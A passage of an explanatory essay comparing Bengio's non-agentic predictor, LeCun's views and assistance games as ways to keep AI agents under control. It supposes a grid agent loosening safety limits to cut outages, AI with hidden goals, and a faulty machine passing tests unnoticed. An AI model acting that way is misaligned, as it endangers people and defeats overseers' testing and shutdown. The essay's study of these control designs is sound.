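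If the argument holds, the training that makes the predictor accurate also makes coordinated deception harder to sustain. This would reverse Russell's expectation that better machines do more damage.

LeCun replied that every useful system has an objective. The predictor does have one, to match its data, but it isn't rewarded for changing the world. LeCun is right about the complete system, because code that runs a power grid needs some way to rank outcomes. Bengio accepts that people want agents with goals. He told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his talks had focused too much on the predictor, and that its first use would be to improve the checks companies already place around untrusted agents.

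People would still have to write the agent's goal, the list of harms and the acceptable level of risk. But they could list bad results instead of bad methods. If a grid agent tries to reduce outages by loosening the safety limits, nobody needs to have forbidden that in advance, as long as "major blackout" is on the list and the predictor forecasts one.

In January 2026, Bengio was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). His evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

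### Where the mistakes end up

Neither design removes misspecification. In an assistance game, the error can be in the prior, the range of preferences the machine can consider or the theory of how people behave, rather than in the objective. In Bengio's design, it can be in the labels on the data, the list of harms or the goals in the surrounding code.

Making the machine uncertain about its objective helps with ordinary omissions. A machine that treats a lake's value as unknown can ask before draining it, and one answer is enough to save the lake. But this works only if the machine recognizes that someone might care about the lake and the person it asks understands the question. An official who approves a technical change to a power grid's sensor limits may not know that the change makes a blackout more likely. People may answer the most important questions least reliably.

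Mistakes in the machine's basic assumptions are harder to correct than a missing term in an objective, because the machine uses those assumptions to interpret every correction. They can also be harder to find. When θ is 0 in Carey's example and the robot has that information, the risky action is the best one, so a faulty robot and a sound one behave identically. Engineers who tested only that case would approve both. An uncertain machine therefore still needs varied testing and repair, as LeCun recommends, along with a shutdown mechanism that does not depend on the machine's beliefs. With that mechanism, engineers can stop the machine and quickly correct an error such as a reversed sign.
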